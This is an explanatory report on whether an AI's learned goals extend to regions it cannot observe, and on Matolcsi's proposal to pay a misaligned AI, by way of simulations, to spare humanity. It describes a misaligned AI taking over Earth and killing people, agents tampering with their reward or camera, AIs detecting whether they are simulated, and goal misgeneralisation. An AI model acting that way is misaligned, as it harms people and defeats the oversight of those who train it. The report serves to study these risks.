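# Whether an AI's Learned Goals Extend to Places It Can Never Observe

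## What is the question, and why would the answer decide whether an offer to an AI counts?

Whether an AI's learned goals extend to places it can never observe is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An AI forms its goals in one environment, using concepts that fit that environment. It may later come to believe that reality contains regions from which no signal can reach it, and its goals may or may not extend to what happens there. For example, an AI that wants paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal with no human value, might want them anywhere or only in the world around it. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as every choice the AI faces concerns the world around it.

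The difference matters for a proposal to trade for human survival. Many alignment researchers fear that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, will seize control of Earth and use its matter and energy for its own ends, killing everyone. Such an AI would not leave Earth alone just because doing so required only a small sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates that an AI with a shell around the Sun would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it collects by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Some writers answer that somebody could offer the AI something in return, and that this could be located somewhere the AI cannot see. The offer would then motivate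 only an AI whose goal gives some value to what happens there.

### The terms

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action it could take, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A learned goal is the aim an AI ends up with through training, which can differ from the aim its developers had in mind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case in which developers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have told that goal apart from wanting the coin.

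An ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to model the world. When an agent replaces or enlarges its ontology, a goal defined in the old terms may no longer be well defined. This is called an ontological crisis. The forum LessWrong's entry on the term gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims based on that faith stop making sense. How an AI might carry a goal across such a change is a separate problem.

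In this report, a simulation is a computer model of a world, detailed enough that an AI inside it could mistake it for the real one. The host world is the world in which someone runs the simulation.

In causal trade, each side's action causes the other to pay, as when a shopkeeper hands over bread for money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), for example, proposes training AIs to prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on more, then paying them directly not to rebel if they turn out misaligned. In acausal trade, the two sides cannot affect each other. Each predicts what the other would do, and does its part because it expects the other, reasoning the same way, to do the same.

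### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) develops the idea into a concrete offer. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on the SL4 message board, and a brief version appears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

The offer starts from a future in which humanity, or a species like it, has built a superintelligent AI that shares its values and has spread across much of the universe. This civilisation spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is just able to take over its world and has not yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computer models are too crude, the civilisation can instead watch life evolve on real planets under an artificial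 sky.

In some of these simulated societies a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise do the humans no harm. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is intelligent or well informed enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, because after that point an AI in the real world would know that no reward was coming. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe, to use as it likes short of torturing sentient beings. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real, the simulators stop it and, at best, give it a server to run on.

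Suppose humanity fails at alignment and a misaligned AI takes control of the real Earth. Matolcsi argues that the AI should reason that successful civilisations run many such simulations, so more AIs are in this position inside a simulation than outside one. By sparing the humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Once it has rewritten itself, it can conquer the rest of the universe. It may grow steadily more certain that no simulators exist, but by then the protection for Earth is in place.

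Matolcsi's figures are rough placeholders. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets for permanently leaving some human population alive and free. He would add as many as ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not mind.

### When an AI would accept

Let q be the AI's credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that it is inside one of these simulations. Let w be the value its goal gives to one planet's worth of paperclips in the host world, relative to one planet's worth nearby. Matolcsi's own example, an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips, sets ten planets against one at face value, which amounts to assuming that w is 1. With w left open, the AI does better by sparing the humans when

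q × w × 10 > (1 − q) × 1.

The left side is the expected gain if the world is a simulation, and the right side is the expected loss if it is not. Moving the terms in q to one side gives q × (1 + 10w) > 1, and so

q > 1 / (1 + 10w).

If the offer is N planets, N replaces 10. The table gives the credence the AI would need for the original offer and for an offer a hundred times larger.

| Weight w | Credence needed for 10 planets | Credence needed for 1,000 planets |
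|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9% | about 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 50% | about 1% |
| 0.01 | about 91% | about 9% |
| 0 | never accepts | never accepts |

Because N and w enter the formula only as a product, a payer can make up for a low weight by paying more. A civilisation that owns galaxies could afford to do that even for an AI that values the host world a hundredth or a millionth as much as its own surroundings. But if w is exactly zero, the required credence is 100% whatever the payment, and no AI's credence can exceed that. So a payer would first need to know whether w is zero.

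The formula leaves out the simulated planet that the AI gives up by sparing the humans if it is in a simulation. If the AI minded that loss as much as losing a real planet, the condition would become q > 1/(10w). The threshold would then rise from 9% to 10% when w is 1, and no credence could meet it when w is 0.1 or less. Under Matolcsi's rules the omission makes little difference, because the simulators step in as soon as the AI turns on the humans, so it would get little use out of the planet. The formula also applies only if the AI values ten planets ten times as much as one, which isn't true of an AI that only wants, say, to survive.

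The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing humans. The quickest way to start an interstellar expansion could be to turn the whole of Earth into a factory and make it uninhabitable, and in that case sparing the humans would delay the expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable with each year of waiting. Allowing for rival alien civilisations, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, and he thinks enough people would agree to give the AI one part in ten million. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the thresholds in the first column still apply.

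A weight above zero is necessary for the trade but far from sufficient. The AI's credence may be too low, or nobody may be willing to give anything in return. Matolcsi also allows that an AI might be smart enough to take over the world and still dismiss any argument about simulators it has never seen.

### Where a payment could be

The host world is one of several places where somebody could pay an AI out of its sight, and the link between the AI's conduct and the payment varies among them.

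If the AI is in a simulation, its link to the host world is causal. The simulators see it spare the humans, so they release it and give it the planets. It cannot see the host world when it decides, but it will once it is released. An AI on the actual Earth that makes the same decision gives up a planet and gets nothing in return. Any gain goes to AIs elsewhere that reasoned as it did. Matolcsi agrees with this description and regards his proposal as essentially an acausal trade between worlds where humanity solves alignment and worlds where it fails. He uses the language of simulations because he finds it less confusing.

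The cosmological event horizon is the distance beyond which events happening now can never affect us, and we can never affect them, because space is expanding. The space beyond it is full of ordinary matter, and a civilisation there could make paperclips on behalf of an AI here. It would have to rely on a prediction of what the AI does, because no news of what the AI did would ever arrive.

Another possible reward is simulated paperclips in a simulation run elsewhere. The AI's behaviour causes the reward if its own simulators set up this second simulation, but not if the reward comes from strangers who have only predicted that behaviour.

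Acausal payments might also come from other branches of the quantum world. Blackshaw and Franklin, in an encyclopedia chapter on the physicist Hugh Everett, explain that his 1957 account of quantum mechanics removed any special role for measurement and held that all possible outcomes in some way occur. In the modern version, there are countless parallel worlds, some of them nearly identical to ours. If that is right, humanity may have solved alignment in some branches and could pay for the branches in which it did not.

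*Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) argues that a rational agent who accepts Everett's picture should care about all her future branches, and that the probabilities in quantum mechanics can be read as how much she cares about each. This argument doesn't seem to cover the branches that matter for an offer to an AI that has already taken over. A human civilisation that solved alignment lies on a branch that split off before the takeover, possibly before anyone built the AI, so it is not in that AI's future. The AI could care about all its own future branches, as Greaves says it should, and still give that one no weight.

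The weight w therefore need not be a single number. An AI could value matter beyond the horizon as much as matter nearby but place no value on paperclips in a simulation.

### Disputes about credence and price

Most of the argument over Matolcsi's proposal has been about whether q can be high enough and whether anybody could or would give enough in return. The chief critic is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Matolcsi's post quotes earlier comments by Soares, and the two argued at length in the discussion below it.

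Soares warns that being 20% confident humanity will succeed does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches leading out of the present. The 20% may only reflect a person's uncertainty about how hard alignment is. If the problem is too hard for this civilisation, nearly all the branches fail together, and the few that succeed have very little weight. Suppose success would take 75 coin-toss coincidences. The surviving branches would then have 2^-75 of the total weight, about one part in 4 × 10^22, and Soares calculates that the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers even if they traded all the matter they had. He later explained that he chose 75 because it marks the point at which a star becomes out of reach, not as an estimate of humanity's actual odds.

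Branches that split from ours long ago contain more survivors who could make the AI an offer, but including them helps less than one might expect. Those survivors have many more doomed populations to think about and less reason to single out ours.

Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is nearly that fixed. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off now. The payers could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours for a proposal made here to be evidence of what they would do, including one whose history parted from ours 200 years ago. He also argues that whether a given researcher was ever born depended on quantum chance, so if several decades of such chance shift the odds of success by less than 2^-75, no researcher's career can shift them by more, and Soares would do better to buy malaria nets. Soares granted that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough starting from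 50 years ago, since different people would then have been born. For a doomed Earth starting from today, his best guess was still that it would take more.

So the two of them disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests, and mostly about how distant a payer can be and still care. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took Matolcsi's side on this point, offered what he considered conservative figures. If evolved species control 1% of everything and devote a millionth of that to saving others from their AIs, the fund comes to one part in a hundred million of everything. This would pay for a planet many times over, but it would only be about equal to Matolcsi's upper limit for the cost of a year's delay.

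Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the world beyond its senses, even if the payers run many more of them to raise q. The formula, rewritten as q/(1 − q) > 1/(Nw), supports this. Running a million times as many simulations multiplies the odds on the left by a million, which has the same effect as keeping the original number and multiplying each payment by a million. Matolcsi agrees for an AI that strictly maximises expected utility. He would still run the many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less consistently and is swayed simply by how likely it is to be in one.

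The survivors making the offer would also have competitors. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here turned its last planet into staples. Matolcsi answers that humanity should be hard to outbid for Earth, because many humans would give up far more than one planet in a world they had won to save Earth in a world they had lost. An AI that values planets in simple proportion would never give up that much for one planet. Soares had raised the related problem that survivors would not know whether to make the AI paperclips or giant gold obelisks. In the simulation version of the offer, they don't need to guess, because the AI receives the planets and makes what it wants from them.

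Soares had argued that simulators could not aim their offer at the AIs that really arise, since AIs that merely look plausible would vastly outnumber them, but he withdrew this argument after a private discussion about the terms of a bet. Simulators could, for instance, wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as their sample. He still thought that the scheme amounts to hoping that aliens will buy us from the AI, and that what they did with us afterwards was more likely to be strange than nice.

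Wei Dai, who has long written on decision theory, questioned whether the offer would ever be honoured. Nobody alive today can bind descendants who have survived and no longer have anything to fear, so an AI cannot be sure that they would keep the promise. Matolcsi conceded that no binding commitment is possible. He compared his promise to a child's solemn vow to spend one part in a hundred million of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult would usually keep. Dai was unconvinced, arguing that people who put resources directly towards their final aims would feel the loss of even that fraction.

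*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different objection. Most of the page deals with a cruder plan, in which today's developers raise an AI in a series of nested simulations so that it never quite trusts reality. It lists several ways the AI could tell reality from a simulation. For example, reality has far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and a plausible history of how the AI came to exist. Matolcsi does not dispute that present-day humans would fail at this, because his simulators are a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies.

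According to a footnote that bears on his offer, a superintelligence might wonder about powerful simulators outside physics but would have no particular reason to think they care how it treats humans. It would have to weigh the remote chance that they do against equally remote ones, such as an alien who will be upset if the humans live, and against the certain usefulness of Earth's resources early in its expansion.

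Matolcsi had already replied to an earlier form of this objection. He argued that an AI asking who would want to simulate Earth on the eve of advanced AI should think first of the descendants of Earth or of a planet like it, and that some people on Earth already say publicly that they would run such simulations and reward the AI. He hoped that a future AI would read his post as evidence of this. The remote possibilities in the footnote cancel out only if nothing favours one over another, and a published intention to reward the AI is at least some evidence for one of them. It is hard to say how much this evidence should influence a superintelligence, and Matolcsi himself says his plan could fail because there are too many possible simulators with too many different purposes.

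None of these disputes settles w, though Soares came close to discussing it in the comments under Matolcsi's post. Distant survivors might need fewer resources to recreate the dead humans in their own simulation than to pay the AI that killed them. Soares wrote that if such scattered, far-off rescues do not feel "particularly real or relevant" to a human reader, there is a decent chance they don't to the AI either. He was discussing rescues, but his point may also apply to payments. An AI that finds distant simulations of humans unreal could also find distant paperclips unreal, and its w would then be at or near zero.

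## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?

An AI will usually have its goal before it comes to believe in places it can never see. It then has to apply the goal to a larger picture of the world, and the weight w it gives those places depends on how it does this.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that models the world using only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The new model is better, but the agent no longer has a method for using it to calculate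 how well it is meeting its goal.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's solution applies to what he calls finite state models. Such a model has a fixed list of possible states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the change of state and the sensor reading can be partly random.

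A set of matrices describes the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix T(x), in which each column lists the probabilities of the next states from one current state. The model also has one sensor matrix A, in which each column lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state. The agent keeps the same sensors and actions when it changes its model. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

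The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each old state. De Blanc translates it to the new states with a map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. This distribution roughly describes which old states the new one corresponds to. The utility of the new state is the average of U over those old states, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting utility function is written U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U".

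The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match up the states exactly if the models have the same structure, and approximately if their structures are nearly the same. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it doesn't have to be a true inverse.

With both maps, an agent can use either model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the effect of action x in the new model using the old one, the agent translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies T₀(x), and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The matrix φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ should therefore be close to T₁(x), and by the same reasoning φT₁(x)φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀(x). The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be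 close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the true distribution and q is the approximation, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes i that p allows. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For example, if a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He treats the models' own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

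Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow the description in de Blanc's text because his printed formula has an extra map in each term, so the matrices can't be multiplied: their sizes don't match.

### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its utility is 1 in the rightmost cell and 0 everywhere else.

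The agent now discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that it should still go to the right end. One could argue, less plausibly, for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

His program looked for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes that reduce the total. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall, and de Blanc's program found several of these. The best of ten runs produced the following φ.

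| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end. The sensors identify the two end cells, so those are easy to match. The new middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, and φ divides it almost equally between the two old inner cells. This makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. If the agent had wanted to be in the second cell, though, the same map would give it utilities that nobody chose, 1 for the new second cell and about 0.5 for the middle cell.

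De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back almost recovers the original state. That is a fair description for states of the old model, where the end cells always come back as themselves and the inner cells do so about 85% of the time. It is less accurate for the new model, where the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours. The old model has no state for the middle cell alone, so translating through it loses the distinction between that cell and its neighbours.

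In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion thread, one reader called the search for an algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. In the coin example, the divergence is 0.37 instead of 0.51 if the 90% coin is the real one and the fair coin is the approximation. De Blanc's total covers translation in both directions, but that doesn't justify choosing this measure, and a different one could lead to a different φ. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

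Whichever measure is used, U∘φ gives two new states the same utility if φ treats them alike, however much they differ. Suppose an agent on a line of ten positions wants to get as far to the right as it can, then discovers that each position is really a block of ten smaller ones. If φ sends every small position to the old one that contained it, utility rises only from one block to the next, and the agent gains nothing by moving right within a block. De Blanc's maps can involve probabilities, so a φ that blends neighbouring positions could make utility rise more smoothly, but only by treating small positions in the same block differently.

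### A room that no sensor shows

The following extension of the corridor is not in de Blanc's paper. It adds the simplest possible unobservable region.

In a version of the original four-cell example, there is a room at the right end, the near room. It is full of paperclips while the agent stands in the fourth cell and empty otherwise, which is why the agent's utility in that cell is 1. The agent then learns that there is also a far room, which is either full of paperclips or empty. The agent can't observe or change what is in the far room. The new model has eight states, written (s, b), where s is the agent's cell and b is whether the far room is full or empty. Moving changes s as before and leaves b unchanged.

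One obvious φ sends (s, b) to s and drops the far room. It reproduces the sensor readings exactly, so A₀φ = A₁. Its counterpart φ⁻¹ sends each cell s to (s, full) or (s, empty) with probability one half each. Then A₁φ⁻¹ = A₀ and φT₁(x)φ⁻¹ = T₀(x). The only errors come from using the old model to predict the new one. The prediction gets the agent's cell right but gives the far room a 50% chance of being full, while in the new model the room stays as it was with certainty. Each column of this prediction therefore has a divergence of ln 2. There are eight columns for each of the two actions, so the total is 16 ln 2, or about 11.1.

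With this φ, the utility of (s, b) is U(s). The agent gets 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, whatever is in the far room, so w = 0. The agent may know that the far room could be full of paperclips, but its goal gives them no value.

Some other φ might have a total below 11.1, for instance by using the old cells to carry some information about the far room, but it would still give the agent no good reason to prefer a full far room. Neither the sensors nor the actions distinguish full from empty, so swapping the two leaves every matrix of the new model unchanged. Any φ that gave extra utility to a full far room would therefore have a mirror image, with the same total, that gave the same extra utility to an empty one. Only the random starting values of De Blanc's search could lead it to one rather than the other. He also requires that the names of states make no difference, and "full" and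 "empty" are only names here.

Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been a rule that more rooms full of paperclips are better. This rule and the original table of numbers assign the same utility to each state in the four-cell model, but they differ in the eight-state model.

| Agent's cell | Far room | Utility from the translated table | Utility from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | empty | 0 | 0 |
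| 1, 2 or 3 | full | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | empty | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | full | 1 | 2 |

The rule doesn't need φ, because the far room is a room and the paperclips in it are paperclips. The rule already covers them, so w = 1. A goal is state-based if, like the table, it lists utilities for the states of one particular model, and kind-based if, like the rule, it concerns a kind of thing. The two agents could always have behaved identically, and training in the four-cell world would have rewarded them equally, but whether they value the far room at all depends on the form in which they hold their goals.

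An agent with the table and an agent with the rule can behave differently once somebody offers to fill far rooms in return for the agent staying out of the fourth cell. Suppose the agent is sure that this person will fill the rooms if and only if it stays out. With the table, going in is worth 1 and staying out is worth 0, however many rooms are offered. With the rule, the agent is indifferent to an offer of one room and accepts an offer of two. An agent that includes the offer in its model can tell a full far room from an empty one by how each comes about, so the argument from swapping them no longer holds. But the φ that drops the far room still reproduces every sensor reading, and w is still zero under that φ.

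A looser translation of the table could avoid the staircase problem. It would require only that the new utilities average to the old one, instead of using U∘φ. On the line, the utilities of the ten small positions in a block must average to the utility of the old position, which allows a smooth slope. For the far room, this requirement does not determine w. If (s, full) has utility U(s) + w/2 and (s, empty) has utility U(s) − w/2, the average is U(s) for any w.

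The agent then needs a further preference to choose among the candidate utility functions, and the natural preferences treat the far room differently. A preference for smooth functions, which give similar values to states that the agent's actions connect, has no effect on w because no action leads from a full far room to an empty one. A preference for symmetry would give equal utility to states that can be swapped without changing the model, which makes w zero. A preference for simplicity could make w zero or nonzero, because leaving out the far room is simpler if the utility function is written as a table, while including it is simpler if the function is written as a rule about rooms.

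### When the agent has to find its paperclips again

A kind-based goal helps only if the agent can recognise the kind in its new model. Pärnpuu distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail, such as the move from atomic to subatomic physics, from changes of context, which leave the level of detail the same. Discovering the far room or more ordinary space is a change of context, and a rule about paperclips should survive it fairly easily. Changes of detail are a bigger problem, because the new model may not contain anything that is obviously a paperclip.

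Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. Arbital was a website that Yudkowsky founded to explain AI safety and other technical subjects. The article describes two obstacles. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since a carbon atom contains protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Even if people did know, they might be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model of the world.

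Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends keeping the old value in such cases and attaching it to whatever the valued thing turns out to consist of. Its main example is a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, not just the feeling of warmth. The species' scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because there is "really" no heat. Or they could accept that heat exists as moving particles and that they should feel about those particles as they have always felt about warmth, in which case they will still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. The article recommends this second reaction as the default.

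Rescuing a goal this way tends to make it kind-based. If warmth is the motion of particles, then there is warmth wherever particles move that way, including where nobody will ever feel it. An AI that treated its paperclip goal like this would probably place some value on ordinary paperclips in ordinary space, even those out of its sight.

Arbital offers this as advice for humans, though, and does not predict that an AI would follow it. According to the article, an agent that has completely stopped caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that cares about moving particles, and neither would have a reason to become like the other. The argument is meant for people who want to resolve their confusion, and it is unclear whether a trained AI would be in that position.

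The advice also becomes less definite when one concept covers different things. Suppose people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing. On learning that the two are physically different, they might keep valuing both or change their minds about one. An AI in the four-cell world could similarly have treated "paperclips" and "paperclips around here" as a single thing. It would have to choose between them when it considered the far room, and it could choose either without giving up any of its earlier judgements.

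Arbital suggests imagining what one would have valued if one had always known the truth. That works quite well for heat, but it gives no answer for the far room, because an agent that had always known about all eight states could have had a table with eight entries, and those entries could have given the far room any weight.

Some goals rest on a mistaken theory. Suppose people had decided that heat is good because of caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed heat to be. When they find out that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever resembles it most, perhaps electricity. According to Arbital, it usually makes more sense to go back to the original feeling about warmth and start again. A human can do this because the feeling came before the theory, but an agent whose whole goal is a table of utilities has nothing earlier to go back to.

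An AI might also translate its goal badly. Its new utilities could depend on details it cannot control, or they could resemble the old ones but with scattered errors. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises warns that people might not notice such changes until something goes wrong. The changes would also make it harder to design an offer, since someone who had worked out the AI's original goal could be promising it something it no longer wants.

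An agent that translates its goal well, and so values the far room, might still take that room into account even if it believes it can't affect it. An AI that only wanted to move one speck of dust on a planet in a distant galaxy, and thought the planet probably didn't exist, would still have a reason to take over the universe in case it did. Similarly, an agent that wants full rooms everywhere would consider any way its choices might affect the far room, however unlikely, such as through an offer from a distant payer.

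### Goals that need no translation

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only the inputs it receives. It may change its mind about what causes them, but the inputs themselves stay the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its inputs depend on its actions, and acts to maximise the reward it receives through one of its input channels.

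De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for those changes. The agent may try to manipulate the reward instead. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would have the same flaw, since it could take over its own camera and show itself pictures.

A goal that depends only on sensor readings gives no value to what the far room contains, because the columns of A₁ for (s, full) and (s, empty) are identical. However often the agent changed its model, w would still be zero. A reward would count only if it eventually affected the agent's inputs, as it might if simulators released the agent from a simulation and then rewarded it.

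There is also reason to doubt that an agent would ever switch ontologies as de Blanc describes. Suppose its builders write both its prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence) and its utility function in terms of one ontology. The agent then never leaves that ontology. If its prior is expressive enough, it finds a hypothesis within the ontology that explains what it sees, and if not, it becomes more and more confused. In both cases the utility function still applies, although perhaps no longer to what the builders had in mind.

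For example, a diamond-maker might have hypotheses that include only worlds of classical atoms, with no nuclei and no quantum mechanics. It measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In our universe, none of its hypotheses describes its surroundings correctly. The simplest one that fits its evidence is a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. So the agent tries to make more diamonds in the world outside this computer. It doesn't value the diamonds around it, because they contain no fundamental carbon atoms. Because the agent kept its old ontology, its goal concerns only the world outside the computer, which doesn't exist.

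An agent with a broader prior would avoid this mistake. Its hypotheses would include worlds with far rooms from the start, so its utility function would have to give those rooms some value, possibly zero. De Blanc's plan for practical use is similar. Programmers would define a utility function for one simple ontology, and an automatic procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The builders would then fix w in advance, even if they never thought about it, and would still need a way to translate the utility function.

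In practice, nobody is likely to write out an advanced AI's prior and utility function in the same terms. The AI will get its goals from training and will have to apply them to many new situations, most of which don't involve a change of ontology. How its values generalise may therefore be the more important question. If they generalise well in ordinary new situations, there is some reason to expect them to survive an ontological crisis too. But this is less reassuring for unobservable places, because it isn't obvious whether an AI whose values had generalised well would value the far room or ignore it.

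Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, works on both kinds of case under the name "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes this as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations. The AI might have to decide what "mass" means once it has learned about special relativity, or whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

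De Blanc's paper ends with a version of the same problem. His method separates an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggests that one might drop this distinction and use a single model, with utilities given for only some of its states. The agent would then have to generalise to the rest, and de Blanc leaves open how it should do so. In the corridor, the single model would have all eight states, and the programmer might give utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for only the four in which the far room is empty. The table (w = 0) and the rule (w = 1) both fit these numbers, as does any other w, because w affects the utility only when the far room is full.

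## Why can training not settle whether a goal covers unobservable places?

An AI in training is much like de Blanc's agent with its half-filled table. Its developers give it feedback on the situations that come up, and it has to extend its goal to all the others. A goal such as making paperclips can be extended in two obvious ways. The wide reading counts paperclips wherever they exist, including places the AI will never observe. The narrow reading counts only paperclips in the AI's own surroundings, so w is zero everywhere else.

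### The same reward in every episode

In reinforcement learning, an AI acts in a long series of episodes and receives a numerical reward in each. The training algorithm adjusts the AI so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose the developers give a reward for every paperclip the AI makes. Let n be the number of paperclips in the region it can affect, and f the number everywhere else. An AI with the narrow goal wants n to be as large as possible. An AI with the wide goal wants n + w × f to be as large as possible, with w above zero. Given a choice between actions a and b, it prefers a when

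E[n | a] + w × E[f | a] > E[n | b] + w × E[f | b],

where E[n | a] is the number of nearby paperclips it expects if it does a. Nothing it does in training has any bearing on f, so E[f | a] equals E[f | b] and the terms with w cancel. What remains is E[n | a] > E[n | b], which is the narrow AI's own test. The two AIs choose the same actions and earn the same reward, whatever the value of w. A million more episodes would not separate them, because the terms cancel in every one.

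They stop cancelling once the AI believes that f depends on its choice, or that its choice is evidence about f. A distant payer tries to create that situation. The AI's reading of its goal would therefore first make a difference when somebody was already relying on that reading.

This is an extreme case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one. Such a maze gives no training signal against the wrong goal. They prove that if the other mazes are rare enough,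 a mouse that always heads for the corner can still come close to the highest possible average reward.

Their remedy is an adversary that looks for the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese. Any mouse that scores nearly as well as possible against this adversary must have learned to behave as the right goal requires, at least in the mazes the adversary can choose from. But this works only if someone can build the mazes that expose a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them. For example, nobody can move paperclips beyond the cosmological horizon and score an AI on the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need other assumptions if every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

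The problem also affects methods that learn a reward function from data, such as human comparisons of an AI's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what such methods could learn from unlimited data. Even a learner that sees the exact total reward for every course of events that can occur in training cannot distinguish between ways of spreading the reward over the steps that give the same totals. It also learns nothing about the reward for events that never occur, which includes events in the far room in the corridor if that room was empty throughout training.

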